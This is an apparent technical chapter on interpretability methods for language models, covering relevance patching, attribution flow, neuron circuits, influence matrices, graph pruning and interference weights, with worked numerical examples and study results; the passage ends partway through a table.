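Relevance patching, or RelP, uses the formula of attribution patching but changes how the gradient passes back through the nonlinear steps. Its rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that explains a network's output by passing a score back from layer to layer. The forward pass stays as it was, and the backward pass follows these rules:

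| Operation | Rule in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Treat the denominator as a constant |
| SiLU | Treat the gating factor σ(g) as a constant |
| Attention | Treat the attention pattern as a constant |
| Multiplying gate by up value | Halve the gradient |

With σ(−2) frozen at 0.12, the score of g in the example becomes −2 × 0.12 = −0.24, which is correct.

The last rule prevents double counting. If the two numbers in a product are 3 and 2, the output is 6. The slope is 2 for the first number and 3 for the second, so multiplying each number by its slope gives each a score of 6, for a total of 12. Halving the gradient brings the total back to 6. Without this rule, a path through five gated MLPs would count 32 times.

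Together, the rules conserve the total score. If the calculation starts from a logit and compares activations with zero, the scores of each step's inputs add up to the score of its output, as long as any constant terms are also assigned their part of the score. Integrated gradients also guarantees a correct total, but it needs several backward passes to approximate the average gradient, while RelP needs one.

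Even when conservation holds, a feature's score can differ from the effect of ablating it. In the three-feature network, RelP gives U and V the same scores as ordinary gradients, 6 and −1.5, and gives D's constant a score of −1. These scores sum to the output, 3.5, but U's score is still twice the effect of ablating it. RelP corrects for curvature, but not for a feature switching off when its input falls far enough.

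*RelP* compared the scores with real patching effects on 100 pairs of Mary-and-John prompts in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the patching effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. The advantage also depends on the task. When Arora and colleagues used RelP to choose edges between whole heads and MLPs in Llama 3.1, the resulting circuits had an average distance of 0.08 from the full model's behaviour over five tasks, the same as with ordinary edge attribution patching.

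### Attribution flow

For an edge from a source neuron s to a target neuron t, Arora and colleagues first compute how much of t's activation comes from s:

edge score = (activation of s) × (∂ activation of t / ∂ activation of s, under the RelP rules)

They then convert this into a share of the final output, which they call the *attribution flow*:

flow from s to t = (edge score ÷ activation of t) × (score of t)

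In the three-feature network, D has an activation of 1.5 and a score of 1.5 × 2 = 3.

| Source | Edge score | Share of D's activation | Flow into D |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| V | −1 | −0.67 | −2 |
| Constant | −0.5 | −0.33 | −1 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |

The edge scores equal the edge weights in an attribution graph, and the flow from U matches its score in edge attribution patching. U's share of D's activation is more than 1 because the contributions from V and the constant have the opposite sign.

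Dividing by the target's activation also makes the signs easier to read. Suppose a neuron has an activation of −2 and raises a logit by 1. A source that supplies −1 of that activation has a negative edge score, even though it helps raise the logit. Its flow is (−1 ÷ −2) × 1 = +0.5.

### Small neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B

Marks and colleagues had found that feature circuits were much smaller than neuron circuits on four kinds of subject-verb agreement. Arora and colleagues revisited the same four kinds using the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They used 300 pairs of sentences for each kind to find circuits, then tested the circuits on 40 other pairs by setting everything outside the circuit to its average value.

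The largest improvement came from treating the MLP's activations just before the down-projection as the neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output after the down-projection. Every neuron in the layer contributes to that output vector, and nothing in the architecture encourages a single coordinate of it to have a meaning. Before the down-projection, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages different neurons to represent different properties. Circuits made of these activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs.

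The change also affected which layers appeared in the circuits. The highest-scoring MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring activations were spread much more evenly through the model. Someone tracing a behaviour upstream through the older kind of neuron circuit would therefore have found few early MLP units.

With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. RelP closed this gap, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neurons also did well when the attribution method had only the original sentences, without counterfactual partners. In Gemma-2-2B, activations again gave circuits about 100 times smaller than MLP outputs did.

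Many of the neurons have recognisable roles. In "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons on "secretaries" are mostly in the middle layers. One of them is active on plural nouns in several languages. On "cars", where the model has to predict the verb, the important neurons are mostly in the last few layers and respond to verb forms and pronouns. The highest score on "secretaries" is 0.151, compared with 0.516 on "cars", so a strict cut-off would first remove the neurons that detect the subject's number.

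### Why direct edges worked better

A circuit consists of neurons and the connections, or edges, between them. To test ways of choosing the edges, Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible edges, and ranked the edges by attribution flow. They dropped a neuron when it had lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges.

The RelP edges were computed in two ways. In one version, gradients could pass through the MLP layers between the source and the target, so the edge score measured the source's total effect on the target. In the other, stop-gradients on those layers left only the direct effect. The direct version did better than both the total-effect version and integrated gradients, reaching over 80 per cent faithfulness with about 100,000 edges.

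The likely reason is that total-effect scores count the same influence many times. A chain of ten neurons in which each acts directly only on the next has nine real connections. Total-effect scoring also adds an edge from each neuron to every later one, which makes 45 edges in all. If nothing else feeds into the chain, conservation gives every edge the same flow. Ranking then doesn't separate the nine real connections from the 36 redundant ones, which take up places that edges to other neurons could have filled.

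When edges are direct, the path of edges still includes an upstream neuron's influence through intermediate neurons. The evaluation ablates whole neurons, so it provides only indirect evidence about individual edges. A wrong edge between two neurons that both stay in the circuit doesn't lower the score.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model can first infer that the state is Texas and then recall that its capital is Austin. Anthropic researchers had traced these steps in one of their own models with a cross-layer transcoder. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions of this kind.

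They attributed the sum of the five highest logits and kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5 per cent of that sum, apart from 12 that they excluded by hand. For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. They then used existing descriptions, which a language model had written, to pick out 23 neurons with clear meanings and sort them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Layers |
|---|---|---|
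| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 |

These are the same groups that Anthropic researchers found in a different model with a different kind of feature. The match is impressive, but people chose the 23 neurons and knew which groups to look for. The group names are also imprecise. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un".

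Arora and colleagues got stronger evidence from steering, in which they multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a number between −4 and 4. When they suppressed the two Texas neurons, the model named the capital of another state. This is expected if the Texas neurons help determine which capital the model names while other neurons determine that the answer is a capital. Steering changed the top answer for every group except "state", so a high attribution score doesn't guarantee that a group can change the answer by itself, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information.

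They also tested one "say a capital" neuron, in layer 23, on all 50 questions. Scaling its activation between zero and twice its normal value could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". A single neuron in a circuit of hundreds rarely has this much control. The result suggests that the model computes the state before this neuron helps convert it into the capital.

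### Dividing up the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues trace circuits through pieces of the model's weights. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices, which they call *subcomponents*:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads one direction v from the matrix's input and writes one direction u to its output. Its activation is the dot product of v with the input. The subcomponents of each weight matrix W, plus an extra term for any remaining difference, add up to W. The subcomponents are trained so that only a few matter on any one input. Removing any combination of the others should leave the output almost unchanged, even when an adversarial search picks the most damaging combination.

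The score for an edge from a source c′ to a target c is

attribution = (∂a_c / ∂a_c′ with all other subcomponents blocked) × a_c′ × g_c′

Here a is an activation, and g is a learned number between 0 and 1 that measures how necessary the source is on this input. Stop-gradients remove the indirect effects, as in sparse feature circuits, and here they apply at every subcomponent except the source.

The method also treats pieces of the attention layers as nodes, including those that determine where a head attends. When the model has to close the bracket in "<u, v", the graph shows outputs of the second attention layer activating a query for an opening bracket in the third. An attribution graph with frozen attention patterns would not show this step. But the edges are still gradients at one point, so they have the usual weaknesses, such as being tiny where attention is saturated.

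Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Two separate routes contribute most to "her". One uses the last attention layer to carry the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost". The other detects the verb "lost" and promotes pronouns that could follow it.

A graph of just six subcomponents contains both routes. By itself, it gives "her" a probability of 0.895, which is higher than the whole model's. But when an adversarial search switched discarded subcomponents back on in the most damaging amounts, the probability fell below 0.0005. Six subcomponents are therefore enough to produce the answer, but not to suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. A graph pruned to withstand such searches had 150 subcomponents and still gave "her" a probability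 of 0.443 in the same kind of search.

| | Whole model | 6 subcomponents | 150 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded parts switched off | 0.586 | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Discarded parts set adversarially | n/a | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

This standard is demanding because an adversarial search can put the model in states that no real text produces, so some of the larger graph may not matter in ordinary use. Still, the six-part graph looks complete by the usual test but leaves out most of what keeps the answer stable.

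### Training models with fewer connections

Tracing would be easier in a model with fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) train transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. Most possible edges then don't exist, so researchers don't have to estimate whether they matter. However, these models are less capable than ordinary ones of the same size. The approach also requires training a new model, so it is mainly useful for studying what circuits can look like.

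### Neurons or dictionaries?

The standard argument against tracing through neurons is that many are *polysemantic*. Anthropic (2023), for example, noted a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Several publications from late 2026 dispute this. Cammarata estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. On this view, many odd combinations arise because a neuron's role grows step by step during training. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak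 activations one includes.

Neurons may also look messy because researchers have mostly examined what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", the name shared by John the Ripper and the evangelist. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the sampled cases. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

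In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) define a neuron's role by its circuits, meaning the upstream neurons that activate it and the downstream neurons that use its output. They studied a Qwen model in which a router sends each token to a few specialised MLPs, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by only 2.9 per cent. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

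Even if most neurons are readable, there may be too many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A circuit for one behaviour needs far fewer, as the agreement circuits show. But the cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku describes all the MLPs with only a few hundred active features per token, though with a sizeable error.

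Transcoders also have the advantage of fixed connections between features at the same position. A gated neuron's connections to upstream neurons vary with the prompt, because the neuron multiplies its gate by its up value, and the effect of changing either one depends on the other's value for that prompt. RelP can score a connection on one input, but the score may not hold for other inputs. The main comparison also tested neurons against SAEs, not transcoders, and only on subject-verb agreement.

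In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons are a sensible place to start on a model that has no transcoders, since they need no training and leave no reconstruction error. Good transcoders, where they exist, still give shorter graphs and connections that are easier to compare across prompts.

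Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is too large for a person to interpret easily, and that better ways of grouping neurons are needed. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) learns features that each combine a few neurons active at the same time. These features steered Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 better than SAE features did, and features with related meanings often shared some of the same neurons.

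## Adding up influence over paths of several steps

An edge in an attribution graph measures what one node contributes directly to another. A feature near the input may have thousands of outgoing edges but none directly to the output, so no single edge shows how much the feature affects the output. Ameisen and colleagues therefore turn the edge weights into shares and combine the shares along every path through the graph. This gives each node a score for its *influence* on the output. They also use this score to decide which nodes to keep.

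### The influence matrix

The calculation has four steps:

1. Replace each edge weight with its absolute value.
2. Divide the weights of the edges entering each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. Give each path a strength equal to the product of the shares along it.
4. Add up the strengths of all the paths between two nodes.

Matrix multiplication takes care of the last two steps. Let A hold the shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Multiplying A by itself adds up the strengths of all two-edge paths, A³ does the same for three-edge paths, and so on. The influence of every node on every other is then

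B = A + A² + A³ + …

In a graph with cycles, this sum could go on for ever. An attribution graph has no cycles, because every edge leads to a later point in the computation. A path can never return to a node, so in a graph with n nodes it has at most n − 1 edges, and the higher powers of A are all zero. If Aᵏ is the last power that isn't zero, then

(I − A)(I + A + A² + … + Aᵏ) = I − Aᵏ⁺¹ = I

where I is the identity matrix. The sum in the second bracket is therefore the inverse of I − A, and

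B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A computer can find this inverse without listing the paths. When the graph has several output tokens, a node's influence on the output is the average of its influence on each token's logit, weighted by that token's probability.

In the three-feature network, leaving out D's constant, the shares are:

| Edge | Weight | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|
| U → D | 3 | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 |
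| V → D | −1 | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |
| D → y | 3 | 3 ÷ 3.5 = 0.857 |
| V → y | 0.5 | 0.5 ÷ 3.5 = 0.143 |

D has one edge to y, so its influence is 0.857. U reaches y only through D, so its influence is 0.75 × 0.857 = 0.643. V reaches y both directly and through D, so its influence is 0.143 + 0.25 × 0.857 = 0.357.

A node's influence is the probability that a random walk starting at y and moving backwards passes through it. At each node, the walk moves to one of the inputs with a probability equal to that input's share, and it stops at a node with no inputs. The walk always ends at U or V, so their influences add up to 1.

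| Feature | Direct effect | Influence | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0 | 0.643 | +3 |
| V | +0.5 | 0.357 | −1.5 |
| D | +3 | 0.857 | +3 |

U has no direct effect, but its influence is almost two-thirds. V's score of 0.357 is misleading because it doesn't show that removing V would raise the output. V's two routes affect the output in opposite directions, but the calculation adds them as if they had the same sign.

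Ameisen and colleagues mention a variant that sets negative weights to zero instead of taking absolute values. In this network, the variant would give U an influence of 0.857 and V an influence of 0.143, which would make V look like a minor supporter of the output. Influence is a share, not a predicted change. Removing U lowers y by 86 per cent, even though U's influence with absolute values is 0.643.

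### Keeping the signs

Absolute values do have the practical advantage that a feature's opposing effects can't cancel out and make it look unimportant. Signed shares can also grow without limit as a node's inputs come closer to cancelling out. In the attribution-flow calculation, U's signed share of D was 2.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) argues against replacing signed contributions with magnitudes. Signed contributions along different paths can be added, even when the paths share edges, as long as each step is linear. The paper also considers an older method for attention weights, which treats the network as a system of pipes and calculates the maximum flow. That method needs positive weights, and it scores a path by its narrowest pipe, so it measures the path's capacity rather than the actual flow. Signed sums may not match the effect of ablation, which isn't linear, because removing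 a component changes what the remaining ones compute.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) carries signed effects through a network with the chain rule. In the experiments, the researchers add a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to the residual stream of Gemma3-27B and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. They want to know how the strength of the injection, s, affects an output quantity L, such as the difference between the logits for "Yes" and "No". For a feature with activation a, they define

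node importance = (1/ΔL) × ∫ (∂L/∂a) (∂a/∂s) ds

where the integral runs from no injection to the chosen strength and ΔL is the total change in L. The first derivative measures how much the output depends on the feature, and the second measures how much the feature responds to the injection. Either can be large without the other. A feature may respond strongly but have its signal filtered out by later layers, or it may have a strong effect on the output but not respond to the injection. Integrating over s serves the same purpose as in integrated gradients.

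The weight of an edge from an upstream feature u to a downstream feature d has one more factor:

edge weight = (1/ΔL) × ∫ (∂L/∂a_d) (∂a_d/∂a_u) (∂a_u/∂s) ds

Node importances sum to 1 only over what the paper calls a *complete cut*, a set of nodes that every path from the injection to the output must cross, with no node in the set downstream of another. The SAE features and errors in the residual stream at one layer, across all token positions, form such a cut. As with attribution patching, summing scores from several layers would count the same influence more than once.

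The small network has no injection, but we can let s raise U from 0 to 2 and V from 0 to 1 at the same rate. This is the path on which U and V earlier received scores of 4.5 and −1. Dividing these by the total change in y, 3.5, gives their node importances:

| Score | U | V | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| Signed node importance | 1.29 | −0.29 | 0.86 |

U and V form a complete cut, and their importances add up to 1. V's importance is now negative, as it should be. The edges into D have weights of 1.29 from U and −0.43 from V, which add up to D's importance of 0.86. The remaining 0.14 comes from V's direct link to y.

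One prominent node in the graph for "bread" is a transcoder feature in layer 45 that is active just before emphatic uses of "no". It pushes the answer towards "No", and the injection suppresses it. Both derivatives are therefore negative and their product is positive, so the feature contributes to a "Yes" by becoming less active. An influence score could show that this feature matters, but not that the injection works by suppressing it.

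Computing the node importances takes about as much compute as four forward passes for each value of s, however many features there are. Computing the edges takes one pass per node, so the researchers do this only between nodes that already have high importance. The method also needs some quantity s to vary, whereas an attribution graph needs only one prompt and no comparison.

### How much of the graph the features explain

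Error nodes have no inputs, so a backward walk through an attribution graph ends at a token embedding or an error node. Ameisen and colleagues use this to measure how much of a graph their dictionary explains. The *replacement score* is the share of end-to-end influence that starts at tokens, which equals the probability that a backward walk ends at one. The *completeness score* is calculated over individual steps, as the share of all inputs that come from features or tokens instead of errors, with each input weighted by the influence of the node that receives it.

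Suppose that U in the small network is a token and V is an error node. The replacement score is U's influence, 0.643. For completeness, 0.857 of y's input and 0.75 of D's input come from something other than an error. Weighting y by 1 and D by 0.857 gives

(1 × 0.857 + 0.857 × 0.75) ÷ (1 + 0.857) = 0.81

Completeness is higher because it gives credit for D, a feature that explains most of y, even though part of D's own input is unexplained.

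The two scores can differ greatly. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", dictionaries with 10 million features gave these results:

| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two dictionaries leave about the same amount unexplained at any single step, so the large gap in replacement scores probably comes from the length of the paths. If one step in five leads to an error, a two-step path avoids errors 64 per cent of the time, and a four-step path only 41 per cent.

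### Shorter paths and merged steps

The powers of A also give the average length of the paths from tokens to the output. In the small network, with U and V as the starting nodes, one-step paths carry 0.143 of the influence and two-step paths carry 0.857, so the average length is 1.86 steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found an average path length of 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

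Much of the difference comes from chains like the seven-step path of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features in layer 1. Merging changes the influence scores as well as the graph's appearance. Without merging, if each feature in a chain got 80 per cent of its input from the one before, a seven-step path would have a strength of only 0.8⁷ = 0.21. The first Copenhagen feature would seem unimportant, even though the later ones just repeat it. The rest of the influence would go to whatever else feeds into the chain, including errors. The repeated features would also take up places in the pruned graph.

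However, merging can hide real steps, such as the exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark features that is missing from the cross-layer graph. If the model really uses this exchange, some of the influence that should pass through the Denmark features bypasses them in the graph, and a researcher would underestimate their role.

The way cross-layer transcoders are trained encourages such shortcuts. Ameisen and colleagues' sparsity penalty depends on the combined length of all of an active feature's decoder vectors. Two perpendicular decoder vectors of length 1 have a combined length of 1.41, so letting an already active feature write to another layer adds little to the penalty, whereas activating a second feature there would incur a separate one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small logical network with a known circuit,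 where the transcoder could replace a computation of several steps with a sum of single steps and still match the network's behaviour. A short average path is therefore not evidence that the model takes so few steps.

### Pruning

Ameisen and colleagues use influence to decide what to keep in the graph. They first keep the nodes with the most influence on the output, enough to account for about 80 per cent of the total. They then recalculate each edge's share of its target's input among the remaining nodes, and score the edge by multiplying that share by the target's influence. They keep the highest-scoring edges, which together make up 98 per cent of the total score. This can remove an edge that supplies most of the input to a feature with little influence, while keeping one that supplies a smaller share of the input to a more influential feature.

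Pruning typically reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues can avoid building the full graph. They start at the logits, repeatedly trace back from the nodes with the highest estimated influence, and count everything they haven't yet traced as error.

In the small network, D and U together have 81 per cent of the total influence, so the same ranking with a threshold of 85 per cent would keep them and drop V. The remaining circuit produced an output of 5 instead of 3.5 because nothing in it inhibits D.

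Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand, as a compromise between keeping important paths and keeping the graph readable. The table below shows the effect of changing the node threshold for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". Pruned nodes count as errors in the completeness score.

| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
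| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The same threshold can produce graphs of very different sizes. The image generators in *DifFRACT* have a text part and an image part, and graphs for text features start out smaller than those for image features but are larger after pruning. Influence is more evenly spread in the text part, so it takes more nodes to reach 80 per cent of it. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, traced a conversation of 14 turns using features that each describe a whole turn instead of a single token. Pruning with the usual thresholds reduced the graph from 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges, but they still had to pick out a readable part by hand.

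The choice of thresholds also affects which connections a researcher reports. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned the same graphs in several ways and counted how often each edge survived. One analysis used nine settings, which combined stricter node thresholds with looser edge thresholds and vice versa. Pairs of the resulting versions of a Gemma-2-2B graph shared, on average, only a third of their combined edges. In another analysis, with three settings, 2.5 per cent of the edges survived all three.

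The surviving edges seem to be the important ones. Parekh patched the nodes they connect with values from a prompt that has a different answer. This moved the output towards that answer 57 per cent as far as patching every node that survived in any setting. Patching an equal number of randomly chosen nodes moved it 20 per cent as far. However, surviving every threshold doesn't show that an edge is right, because all the settings start from the same graph. The correlation between how often an edge survived and the effect of ablating it was only 0.29.

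### Many weak edges

Most of the edges that pruning removes are weak, but there are many of them. In one of Parekh's analyses, 625 edges carried 78 per cent of the total absolute edge weight, and it took another 35,725 edges to reach 96 per cent.

A feature may depend on many small inputs together. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1 and receives 0.8 from one upstream feature and 0.01 from each of 40 others. The inputs sum to 1.2, so the feature is active. A pruned graph might show only the edge of 0.8, which by itself would leave the feature inactive. The graph would correctly identify the largest contributor but wrongly imply that it is enough to activate the feature.

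Instead of pruning, researchers can train transcoders that have few connections to begin with. The fixed strength of the connection between two features, which depends only on their learned vectors, is called a *virtual weight*. During training, a learned mask sets most of these weights to zero, and a penalty discourages connections the transcoder doesn't need. The transcoder must still reproduce the model's activations when each feature receives input only through the remaining connections. Two features are then either connected on every prompt or on none, and researchers don't need to choose a cut-off for each graph.

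This approach is still at an early stage and has several difficulties. Fewer connections make it harder to reconstruct the model's activations accurately. A straightforward mask needs an entry for every pair of features, which is about a trillion entries for two layers with a million features each. Feature splitting increases the number of connections needed, because each of the narrower features needs its own. The approach also still takes its attention patterns from the original model.

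### Testing influence against ablation

To test whether influence predicts what happens when someone changes the model, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured the KL divergence between the model's output before and after. They then compared the size of this effect with the feature's influence, its direct edge to the logit, and its activation. On average, influence correlated best with the effect of ablation, followed by the direct edge and then activation. The advantage over direct edges suggests that including paths through other features helps predict how much a feature matters to the output.

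In a second test, Ameisen and colleagues took pairs of features, ablated the upstream one, and recorded the relative change in the downstream one's activation. The Spearman correlation between this change and the influence score was 0.72. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so this shows that pairs with higher influence scores generally had larger effects, but not that the scores predicted the size of each effect. Among the pairs they plotted, few had a high score but no effect, or a low score but a large effect.

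Several choices made the test easier to pass. Attention patterns stayed frozen, as they do in the graph, and the ablation fixed the MLP outputs over a range of three layers. Ameisen and colleagues note that under these conditions an experiment is almost bound to confirm the direct edges. The predicted knock-on effects are the informative part, but the figure of 0.72 doesn't separate them from the direct effects. The comparison also ignored signs, so a feature that suppressed another would still have counted as a success if the graph had predicted excitation. Predictions also get worse with more layers between the two features.

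Der and colleagues checked the signs of edges in their graphs, which connect features at layers 6, 11, 16 and 21 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, so each edge spans at least five layers. They added a vector of length 1 along the source feature's direction and measured the change in the target's pre-activation. Over 300 conversations, the direction of the change matched the sign of the edge in at least 95 per cent of cases on every graph. Agreement on the size of the effects was weaker and declined as conversations got longer. They tested only the 40 strongest edges in each graph and added a vector of fixed length instead of removing the feature, which may favour a linear estimate.

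## Features that matter because of what they activate

Influence scores estimate how much a feature matters to an output, but not what it contributes. For a feature in the middle of a model, the best clue to its role is often which later features it activates. Two features can respond to the same words and favour the same output tokens, yet have different effects because they activate different later features.

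### An acronym assembled in steps

The 18-layer research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG" in several steps. In Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graph, features on "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote that word's initial in the right position. For example, a feature labeled "say _A" promotes an A as the second letter. These features in turn activate "say DA_" and "say DAG" features. The "Analytics" features also affect the logit directly through attention heads, but they contribute mostly through the "say" features.

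Downstream connections also help decide which differences between features matter. Three features are active on "Digital", and they respond to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for this prompt. All three features have positive edges to the same later features, so Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one group.

The graph was tested by reversing the sign of each group's activations. Reversing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" group weakened "say DA_", as expected. Reversing "say _A" had little effect on the logit, and the effect became clear only at −5 times the group's normal value. The "say _A" group contains a single feature, compared with six for "say D_", and its influence on the logit passes through "say DA_". A weak response to a mild intervention is therefore poor evidence that a feature plays no part.

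The measured effect also depends on the last layer at which researchers hold the intervention in place. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so they choose a range of layers and fix the MLP outputs there at their ordinary values plus the change in the feature's own contribution. This prevents other features in that range from responding. The "say" features are in layer 13 and later. If the range ends before layer 13, they respond to the altered residual stream and pass the change on. If the range includes them, their contributions stay at the ordinary values, and only the direct route can carry the change.

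Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing an "Analytics" feature to level off before layer 13 and shrink as the intervention range extended towards the last layer. U in the three-feature network behaves the same way, since it affects y only if D can respond. Someone who extended the intervention to the last layer could wrongly conclude that the "Analytics" features hardly matter.

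### Two features for "green"

The two "green" features in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* look alike by the usual descriptions. Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner asked a model for the colour of grass in one word and found both features active on the same token, in similar middle layers. For each feature, the texts that activated it most were mainly computer code about the colour green, and the output tokens it directly promoted were all related to green.

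Suppressing feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing feature A did not change it. The features downstream of A relate to hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages. Some predict the next digits of a code, and others detect the syntax for setting a colour. The features downstream of B relate to naming colours in several languages and in code, and one of them promotes the word "green".

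This suggested a prompt on which A should matter. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed A, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). This is stronger evidence than an explanation made up after the fact, because the downstream features had suggested the result in advance. But the study reports no test of B on the hex question, so B may contribute to both answers.

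A question about the colour of a sapphire gave a similar result. All three candidate features seemed to be about blue, but one had downstream connections to colours in general, and another to the red, green and blue channels that screens use. Only the third was consistently connected to naming the colour blue, and it was the only one that changed the answer when suppressed, from "blue" to "red".

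### Virtual weights and interference

An attribution graph gives a feature's downstream connections on one prompt. To describe what the feature does more generally, researchers need a measure that covers many prompts. The obvious starting point is the virtual weight, which is fixed once the dictionary has been trained. For a cross-layer feature s and a later feature t, Ameisen and colleagues define it as

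virtual weight of s → t = (sum of the decoder vectors that s writes before t reads) · (encoder vector of t)

As with ordinary transcoders, s contributes its activation times this weight to t at the same token position, plus whatever attention heads carry.

Many large virtual weights have no useful role. A model has far more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the feature vectors can't all be perpendicular. Three unit vectors in a plane, for example, can be at most 120 degrees apart, which gives each pair a dot product of −0.5 even if the features are unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such unwanted connections *interference weights*.

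Interference between features appeared in small networks that had to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself, so any connection between different features was interference. Two networks trained from different random starting points both had positive real connections, but the interference in one was unrelated to that in the other. In a more complicated version, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so removing small weights would discard some real connections and keep some interference.

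Language models show signs of the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest virtual weights from a feature that promotes the names of games led to features with no clear connection to games. In a larger sample, they checked which connected features were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. A significant share of even the strongest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile, connected features that were never active together. Some of these pairs might be active together in other text, so this evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

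Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found that in a one-layer transformer, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" directly to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse, but it usually does little harm because other parts of the model outweigh it.

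Large virtual weights are not always misleading. In the same model, a feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to tokens that belong in Chinese text, and these weights improved the predictions. Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so a weight's size alone doesn't show whether it helps the model.

### Weighting connections by joint activity

One way to reduce interference is to count a connection only when both features are active. With a for activation and an average over many tokens, Ameisen and colleagues define the *expected residual attribution*, or ERA, as

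ERA of s → t = average of (aₛ on tokens where t is active, and 0 elsewhere) × virtual weight

This is the average contribution that s makes to t through the residual stream. Weak activations often have unclear meanings, so a second version gives more weight to tokens where t is strongly active. This is the *target-weighted expected residual attribution*, or TWERA:

TWERA of s → t = [average of (aₛ × aₜ) ÷ average of aₜ] × virtual weight

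Dividing by the average of aₜ also prevents a target from ranking highly just because it is often active. This matters when researchers use TWERA to rank the targets of a single source, as in the "green" study.

Take an invented sample of ten tokens in which a target T has an activation of 4 on one token, 1 on another and 0 on the rest. Its average activation is 0.5. Five sources connect to it:

| Source | Virtual weight | Activation | ERA | TWERA |
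|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | Active only where T is off | 0 | 0 |
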